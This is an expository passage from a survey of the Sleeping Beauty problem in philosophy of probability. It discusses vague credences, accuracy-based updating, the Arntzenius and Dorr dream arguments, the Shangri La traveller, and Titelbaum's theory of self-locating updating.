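Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, adds a case with two fair coins. Beauty wakes on both days whatever happens, and sees one coin on Monday and the other on Tuesday. If she sees heads, she learns that at least one coin landed heads, which leaves three equally likely results, and the coins match in only one of them. So by the Halfer Rule, her confidence that they match should fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and the same is true if she sees tails. Under the Thirder Rule, the matching result counts double because it contains two wakings at which she sees heads, so her confidence stays at 1/2. If evidential theorists really are committed to the Halfer Rule, this is a serious problem for them.

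### A range instead of a number

Someone who doubts that Beauty has a precise degree of belief could still represent her opinion by a range. Monton shows how van Fraassen might do this, treating her as he treated the man who will forget which day he ate a croissant. Like Elga, he averages the 1/2 she should give heads on Monday and the 0 she should give it on Tuesday, but he leaves the weights open. If x is her degree of belief that it is Monday, then

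P(heads) = x × 1/2 + (1 − x) × 0 = x/2

If her opinion about the day is entirely vague, x can be anything from 0 to 1, and her opinion about heads ranges from 0 to 1/2. Her Sunday degree of belief, 1/2, is in this range, so she satisfies van Fraassen's general form of Reflection.

Monton then argues that the answer fails. Suppose that a year from now the croissant eater, whose opinion covers the whole range from 0 to 1, watches a reliable, dated video that a stalker took of him eating the croissant. He should now be confident that he ate it. But the standard way to update a vague opinion is to conditionalize every probability function in the set that represents it, and conditionalizing cannot raise a probability of 0 or lower a probability of 1, so his opinion would still run from 0 to 1. Monton thinks Beauty has the same problem. When she learns that it is Monday, her opinion about heads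 should become precise, but that opinion cannot become 1/2 if her range includes 0.

The objection is weaker for Beauty than for the croissant eater. Given that it is Monday, her degree of belief in heads is (x/2)/x, which is exactly 1/2 for every x above 0. At x = 0, she is certain that it is Tuesday and the formula divides by zero. If she excludes x = 0, her range still contains 1/2, so it satisfies Reflection, and it shrinks to exactly 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. Excluding extremes would not help the croissant eater, because unless the video is conclusive, a function that starts close enough to 0 will stay close to 0 after he has watched it.

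None of this applies directly to Arntzenius, because he proposed no range, and by 2003 he had rejected vague degrees of belief as a way to handle memory loss. He does need to explain how Beauty regains a definite opinion when she learns that it is Monday. She could presumably return to what she believed on Sunday about the coming Monday, since she now knows that the reset has not happened yet.

His proposal also implies different betting behavior than a range does. Monton notes that, on one well-known account of vague opinion, a person whose range for heads includes 0 will refuse every bet on heads, even at a million to one. Arntzenius's Beauty would take that bet, because on Sunday she can calculate that its expected value is 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $2 = $499,999.

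In 2014 Daniel Singer defended the range from 0 to 1/2 for a different reason. He argued that Beauty's evidence is incomplete and does not justify a precise degree of belief. To keep the range, he has to reject even Elga's narrow principle of indifference, and he offered a new objection to it. If T1 and T2 must be equally likely, then x/2 = 1 − x, so x is 2/3 and the range narrows to the single value 1/3. Brian Weatherson had earlier made a related suggestion, discussed by Briggs, that someone who does not know where she is might treat the possibilities alike by being equally vague about each, without giving them equal probabilities.

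### Accuracy when memory may fail

In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) asks how Beauty should update when she may be unable to follow the ideal rule. Schwarz starts from nearly the same diagnosis as Arntzenius but concludes that Beauty should have a definite degree of belief. In the blog post *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz credits Arntzenius with seeing that Beauty's situation is a case of "enforced non-ideality".

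Schwarz judges a way of updating by how accurate Beauty can expect her resulting beliefs to be. If she looked ahead only to Monday, the best result would be certainty that it is Monday and a degree of belief of 1/2 in heads. But if the coin lands tails, she will form the same beliefs again on Tuesday, and he argues that both occasions should count. He averages her accuracy over the two, which gives H1 a weight of 1/2 and T1 and T2 a weight of 1/4 each. On any suitable measure of accuracy, her best degrees of belief match these weights. Lewis gives the same numbers, and Schwarz also accepts Lewis's view that her degree of belief in heads should be 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday.

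If Schwarz added the two tails occasions together, he would get 1/3. His main reason for averaging instead is a case in which a machine will scan a man called Fred, destroy him and recreate him on a moon called Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine will also make a second Fred on another moon, Tuesday. By the total measure, Fred should wake up 2/3 confident of tails. Similarly, someone undecided about a theory in physics on which people constantly split into copies should grow more confident of it every day, without new evidence. Schwarz finds this implausible, but many thirders would disagree, at least about Fred, since his case closely resembles Beauty's.

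Although Schwarz is a halfer, he agrees that Beauty's evidence supports heads only to degree 1/3. Her knowledge of the experiment favours none of the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. Being awake rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, and the other three remain equally likely. But he thinks that what she believes now should depend on her earlier beliefs as well as her present evidence, as it does for anyone who conditionalizes. On this account, halfers and thirders disagree largely about whether rationality constrains how beliefs change over time, or only how they fit the evidence at each moment.

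If Schwarz is right, Arntzenius gave up too early, because accuracy determines a degree of belief for Beauty where bets could not. Ackermans (2026), who also argues against Lewis with a version in which Beauty dreams, replies in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* that this number depends on a detail that should not matter, namely whether the researchers erase her memory of Monday if the coin lands heads. They don't in Schwarz's version, but they do in Lewis's, where they erase it on Monday night however the coin lands, and in Elga's, where they erase her memory after every waking. If they erase Monday after heads, Beauty next wakes on Wednesday with nothing more recent than Sunday to update from, so Schwarz's rule averages over Wednesday too.

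| When the researchers erase her memory | Occasions on heads | Occasions on tails | Degree of belief in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday night, only on tails | Monday | Monday, Tuesday | 1/2 |
| Monday night, in any case | Monday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday | 1/3 |
| After every waking | Monday, Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | 3/7 |

In the last row, for example, H1 has half of 1/2, or 1/4, and T1 and T2 each have a third of 1/2, or 1/6. Beauty knows on waking that it is not Wednesday, so only these three weights matter, and heads gets (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 3/7. Arntzenius's own version of the experiment belongs in this row.

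It is hard to see why her beliefs on Monday should depend on what she will remember on Wednesday. Ackermans makes the problem worse with a case in which tails leads to a million wakings, each followed by a memory erasure, and the researchers tell her the day as soon as she wakes, except on Monday and Tuesday. When she wakes and nobody tells her the day, she is in the same position as in the original case. But the rule averages over all million wakings, so it gives the two uninformed tails wakings almost no weight and implies that she should be about 99.9998 percent confident of heads.

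To repair the halfer position, Ackermans suggests averaging only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart. This gives 1/2 in all three versions and in the case with a million wakings. But he doubts that this is enough. If accuracy matters, Beauty should also care how accurate she will be later on Monday, once the researchers have told her the day. When he gives those later beliefs the same weight as her waking ones and uses the Brier score, her best degree of belief in heads on waking is about 0.42.

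Schwarz has a reason not to look that far ahead. Suppose you will die soon after waking if a coin lands heads and live a long life if it lands tails. Averaging accuracy over your whole future would require you to wake up confident of heads, because your single opinion after heads would count as much as a lifetime of opinions after tails. He therefore averages only over the beliefs that come directly from the next update. But he admits he has no fully general rule for which later beliefs should count, and Beauty's degree of belief in heads depends on which ones do.

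## The dreamer and the traveller to Shangri La: Arntzenius changes his answer

A year after suggesting that Beauty might do best with no definite degree of belief in heads, Arntzenius accepted both Elga's answer of 1/3 and Elga's argument for it in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003). He does not appear to discuss his earlier proposal there or explain why he dropped it. But Sleeping Beauty is one of five puzzles in the paper, and the other four suggest a reason. In them, people whose minds are working properly violate both conditionalization and Reflection.

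### The dreaming case

Arntzenius adds an argument of his own for 1/3. Suppose that whenever the researchers let Beauty sleep through a morning of the experiment, she dreams that she is waking up. The dream feels just like waking until she pinches herself. When she seems to wake, there are four possibilities:

- Monday, heads, awake
- Monday, tails, awake
- Tuesday, tails, awake
- Tuesday, heads, dreaming

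Beauty has this experience on both mornings however the coin lands, so she learns nothing from it about the coin or the day, and she gives each of the four possibilities a credence of 1/4. Then she pinches herself and finds that she is awake. This rules out "Tuesday, heads, dreaming", so she conditionalizes and gives each of the other three a credence of 1/3.

In the original case, Beauty knows at once that she is awake. Arntzenius assumes that the order in which she gets her evidence does not matter, so her degree of belief in heads should be 1/3 there too.

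Unlike Elga's argument, this one does not rely on the claim Lewis rejected, about what Beauty should believe once she learns that it is Monday. But it requires her to begin with four precise credences and to conditionalize on the pinch. In 2002 Arntzenius objected to Elga's argument for making assumptions of this kind.

Cian Dorr independently published a similar argument in *Analysis* in 2002. In his version, Beauty wakes on both days whatever happens, and the coin decides which of two drugs she gets on Monday. After tails, she gets a drug that destroys her memory of Monday, and after heads, a weaker one that only delays the memory until a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. During the first minute after waking, her degree of belief in each combination of coin result and day should be 1/4. If the minute passes and no memory returns, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday, and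 her degree of belief in heads falls to 1/3.

### Two roads to Shangri La

In the paper's first puzzle, a man is travelling to Shangri La. Its guardians admit people only if they no longer know, once inside, which route they took. The guardians toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, he goes by the mountains and keeps his memories of the journey. If it lands tails, he goes by sea, and as he arrives the guardians replace his memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. He knows all this before he sets out.

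Suppose the coin lands heads. The traveller's degree of belief in heads is 1/2 before he leaves and rises to 1 when he sees the mountains. Arntzenius argues that it should fall back to 1/2 when the traveller reaches Shangri La, because he would now remember mountains whichever way the coin had landed. He has lost no memories, and is unsure only because the guardians would have changed his memories if he had taken the other road.

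Conditionalization does not allow this fall, because it can never lower a degree of belief of 1. The traveller also violates Reflection. On the mountain road he is certain that he will soon be 1/2 confident of heads, so Reflection requires him to be 1/2 confident already. The proviso about cognitive mishaps doesn't apply, because he doesn't suffer one on this road.

A traveller who is certain of heads because he remembers the mountains would also be certain of heads after every journey by sea, and he would be wrong each time. This counts against the reply that a traveller who really does remember the mountains can be certain, because a real memory justifies certainty even if a false one would feel the same.

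### From forced irrationality to rational change

Arntzenius concludes that a rational person's degrees of belief can change in two ways that conditionalization does not cover. They can spread out, as the traveller's do when he arrives. Two different journeys would have left him in the same state of mind, so he must divide his confidence between them again. Self-locating beliefs also have to shift as time passes, because "it is now noon" soon stops being true. John Collins's example involves only the shift. A prisoner has two clocks set an hour apart and trusts them equally. He knows that a guard will turn off his light at midnight if a coin landed heads. He can therefore foresee that at 11:30, with his light still on, his degree of belief in heads will be 1/2 if the clock that is ahead is right, or 1/3 if that clock is wrong and already shows 12:30.

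In 2002 Arntzenius treated this kind of change as irrationality that the drug forces on Beauty, whereas in 2003 he considers such changes strange but rational. The traveller's case is a good reason to prefer the later view. His memory is under threat, yet there is a clear answer to how confident of heads he should be. So a threat to Beauty's memory is not enough to show that she should have no definite degree of confidence in heads. But the traveller's case doesn't settle what that degree should be. He can go by the known chance of the coin because he has no doubts about what day it is, while halfers and thirders disagree over how to treat Beauty's doubts about the day.

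Van Fraassen suggested that the traveller's opinion about the coin should become completely vague when he arrives. This would save Reflection, just as van Fraassen's answer about the forgotten croissant does. Arntzenius replies by comparing the traveller with another man in Shangri La, who knows that a fair coin chose his road but has never known which road it was. This second man should be 1/2 confident of heads. The first traveller now has no better information about the coin than the second man does, so there is no reason for the first traveller's opinion to be any vaguer.

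This reply does not directly refute the 2002 proposal. Arntzenius had denied that Beauty has a precise degree of belief in heads because causal and evidential decision theorists need different degrees of belief to arrive at the same bets. That problem does not arise for the traveller. He can bet once when he arrives, whichever way the coin landed, so both theories make even money fair. But if the dreamer should be 1/3 confident of heads after her pinch, then Beauty, who has the same evidence without having dreamed, should presumably be 1/3 confident too. The 2002 proposal would then be wrong, unless its defender also denied that the dreamer has precise degrees of belief.

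A later paper, *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, tries to keep a form of Reflection by generalizing it to cover self-locating belief and forgetting. Its examples include Sleeping Beauty and Shangri La.

### Bradley's objection and the lucid dream

Bradley (2003), in *Sleeping Beauty*, accepts Dorr's calculation but denies that it applies to the original case. With the weaker drug, Beauty's memories would have returned if it were Tuesday and the coin had landed heads, so she could have discovered both facts. The absence of those memories is therefore evidence against heads. In the original experiment, she sleeps through Tuesday after heads and could never make this discovery, so Bradley concludes that she has no such evidence to update on. His objection also applies to Arntzenius's dreamer, who would have discovered the fourth possibility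 if the pinch had failed.

Ackermans designed another dream case to avoid this objection. Whichever way the coin lands, Beauty has a lucid dream, one in which she knows she is dreaming, early on both Monday and Tuesday, and the researchers erase her memory on Monday night. She therefore cannot tell the two dreams apart. Later in the day they wake her, unless it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, in which case she stays asleep and never learns that this is so.

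The argument begins from Lewis's own premises. He held that waking gives Beauty no evidence relevant to the coin. Before she wakes she has even less to go on, so during the dream her degree of belief in heads should still be 1/2. Part of this must go to heads and Tuesday, which she cannot yet rule out. Let x be the part that goes to heads and Monday, so that x is less than 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out heads and Tuesday and conditionalizes:

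P(heads) = x / (x + 1/2)

This is below 1/2 for every x below 1/2. If x is 0.4, her degree of belief in heads falls to about 0.44. To get exactly 1/3, Ackermans also assumes that during the dream she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, and that the day is then independent of the coin. These assumptions make x equal to 1/4, so her degree of belief in heads becomes (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3.

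A halfer might object that Beauty may conditionalize on being woken only if she could also have learned that she wasn't woken. Ackermans answers with a case in which you don't know which day in June it is. Someone tosses a coin, and if it lands heads and today isn't June 1, you will die in five seconds. When you survive, you should become much more confident of tails, even though you could never have learned that you hadn't survived. If you began with equal confidence in all thirty days, your degree of belief in heads should be (1/60) / (1/60 + 1/2), or 1/31.

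### The replies still open to halfers

A halfer could say that Beauty should be certain during the dream that it is Monday. She would then learn nothing new from waking or hearing the date, and her degree of belief in heads would stay at 1/2 all day. But Lewis could not say this, because he thought her degree of belief in heads should rise to 2/3 when she learned the date.

A second reply is that the original Beauty does not dream, or that the rules of rational belief do not apply to people who are asleep. Ackermans points out that the standard description leaves open whether she dreams, and that memories of these dreams would give her no evidence about the coin. Anyone who thinks that people with the same relevant evidence should have the same degrees of belief must therefore treat the two Beauties alike. A halfer can reject that principle and hold, like Schwarz, that earlier beliefs matter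 too. But a Beauty who has not dreamed can still work out what she would have believed if she had, and it is hard to see why she should ignore the answer. Ackermans admits that this does not rule out every reply of this kind.

Schwarz can also avoid the argument, because in his version the researchers erase Beauty's memories of Monday only after tails. If she were dreaming on Tuesday after heads, she would remember Monday. A dreamer without such memories can already rule out that possibility, so she learns nothing new by waking. The repaired version of his accuracy rule also gives a halfer a general basis for treating the cases differently. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 if Beauty has no dreams. If she does have them and the researchers always erase Monday, it gives each of the four dream possibilities 1/4, so heads gets 1/3 when she wakes. But the halfer must then accept that a dream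 containing no information about the coin changes how confident Beauty should be of heads.

Double halfers reject the update itself, because they conditionalize only on what Beauty learns about the world, and she knew on Sunday that the researchers would wake her at least once. They can still agree that your survival in the June case is evidence for tails, since the date of the toss is a fact about the world. Beauty's case differs because both days occur whichever way the coin lands, and she is unsure only which of them is today.

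Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, defends double halfing by arguing that what people should believe now does not depend directly on what they believed earlier, or on which past and future people they are identical to. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty only on Monday, but after tails they create a duplicate who wakes on Tuesday in the same state of mind. If Beauty wants to minimize her own total inaccuracy, her best degree of belief in heads is now 1/2 rather than 1/3, because only one of the two wakings after tails is hers. Builes thinks that it should make no difference whether the second sleeper is Beauty or a duplicate, and that Beauty should care only about the accuracy of her present beliefs. Since she doesn't know which waking this is, she should average over the possibilities, which gives 1/2 in both cases.

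He also uses an example from Hannes Leitgeb to show what thirding might lead to. Suppose history is equally likely to happen once or repeat forever. If Beauty should favour tails because it contains more wakings like this one, by the same reasoning we should be certain that history repeats. Dorr accepts a limit on thirding that would avoid this. In *A challenge for halfers*, he says he thinks 1/3 is exactly right only if the expected amount of conscious, rational life does not depend on the toss. If Beauty knew she was the only rational being in the universe, and would be conscious for twice as long after tails, her answer should be 1/2. This is why he had her wake on both days in his 2002 version. The effect is ordinarily negligible, but it means even Dorr thinks an extra waking can sometimes change the answer.

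### Titelbaum's argument from updating

In *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, Titelbaum (2008) argues for 1/3 from a general theory of updating, without using bets or a principle of indifference. He would conditionalize between two times only if the person is still certain, at the later time, of everything she was certain of earlier. *Stopping to Reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2004), a reply to Arntzenius, had noted that statisticians have long accepted a similar limit on conditionalizing.

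Titelbaum holds that this rule can handle Arntzenius's examples, and Shangri La is an easy case. The traveller is certain while on the road that the coin landed heads, but not when he arrives, so the rule does not connect those two times. It does connect his arrival with his departure, if we set aside his beliefs about what time it is. Since he left, he has gained only a memory of mountains that he knew he would have however the coin landed, so his credence in heads should be 1/2. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that none of the five puzzles requires a departure from conditionalization. Its author believed that Arntzenius had come to agree.

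Self-locating beliefs need a second principle, because a person is bound to lose certainties such as "today is Sunday". Titelbaum replaces words like "today" and "now" with descriptions that keep the same reference over time. For example, Olga wakes to find her clock blinking 6 a.m., which shows that it reset during the night and may be a few hours off. She goes back to sleep and wakes again when the clock shows 2 p.m. To judge whether it is now afternoon, she can use the probability she earlier gave to her second waking being in the afternoon, given that the clock would then show 2 p.m.

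Beauty cannot do this when she wakes, because no such description is certain to pick out today. Titelbaum therefore follows Elga in having the researchers tell her the day before Monday ends. He first compares Monday morning with Monday night. What "today is Monday" says stays the same between those times, so she can conditionalize on it. If she is awake and the coin landed heads, it must be Monday, so

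P_night(heads) = P_morning(heads) / P_morning(Monday)

Since Beauty is not certain in the morning that it is Monday, her degree of belief in heads must rise during the day. Lewis agreed with this much. Titelbaum then compares Monday night with Sunday night. She knows the day at both times, so she can replace "today" with its name. Once she does, nothing she has learned since Sunday bears on the coin, so her degree of belief in heads on Monday night must equal the 1/2 she had on Sunday. It must then have been less than 1/2 on Monday morning. Unlike Elga, Titelbaum does not appeal to the coin's known chance at this step, so Lewis would need a different answer.

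Double halfers deny that Beauty's degree of belief in heads rises when she learns that it is Monday. Nick Bostrom argued that when she is told the day, she also learns that somebody has told her. Titelbaum replies that she knew she would be told the day at every waking, so she learns from this only that some time has passed.

To get an exact number, he uses the coloured papers of Technicolor Beauty. When she sees red, "the red-paper day" is a description that she knows picks out today. She can then conditionalize her Sunday beliefs on the fact that she wakes on the red-paper day, which is certain after tails but has a probability of only 1/2 after heads:

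P(heads) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

Titelbaum answers halfers who object that the paper changes the problem by considering Beauty just before she sees it. She knows that her degree of belief in heads should be 1/3 whether the paper turns out to be red or blue, so it should be 1/3 already. Dorr makes the same point with the weather. If each day's weather is equally likely to be any of n kinds, and Beauty conditionalizes only on waking at least once in the weather she sees, her degree of belief in heads becomes n/(3n − 1). This is 1/2 when n = 1, 2/5 when n = 2, and close to 1/3 when n is large. Dorr finds it absurd that her degree of belief should stay at 1/2 while her eyes are shut when she knows that anything she sees will lower it.

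Arntzenius's earlier point that bets do not reveal degrees of belief does not count against this argument, but his worry about memory loss might. Titelbaum discusses the 2003 paper's version of that worry and does not cite the 2002 paper. He accepts that conditionalization can fail when people merely suspect that they have forgotten something. But he says that the threat of forgetting does not make Beauty lose any certainty she had on Sunday, and only prevents her from becoming certain that it is Monday. He adds that replacing the second waking with a duplicate of Beauty in another room would produce the same puzzle without memory loss.

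Monton's example of the 24-hour periods shows that this is not quite right, because in it the threat of forgetting does make Beauty lose a certainty she had on Sunday. Titelbaum's calculation still holds, because once she sees the coloured paper she can redescribe the period in the same way as the day. But his defence of the calculation needs amending.

Titelbaum's theory may also be less stable than he hoped. *Titelbaum's Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty*, published in *Erkenntnis*, argues that the theory gives the halfer's answer if the puzzle is changed very slightly. Titelbaum had criticized halfers whose answer would change if a fly buzzed into Beauty's room.
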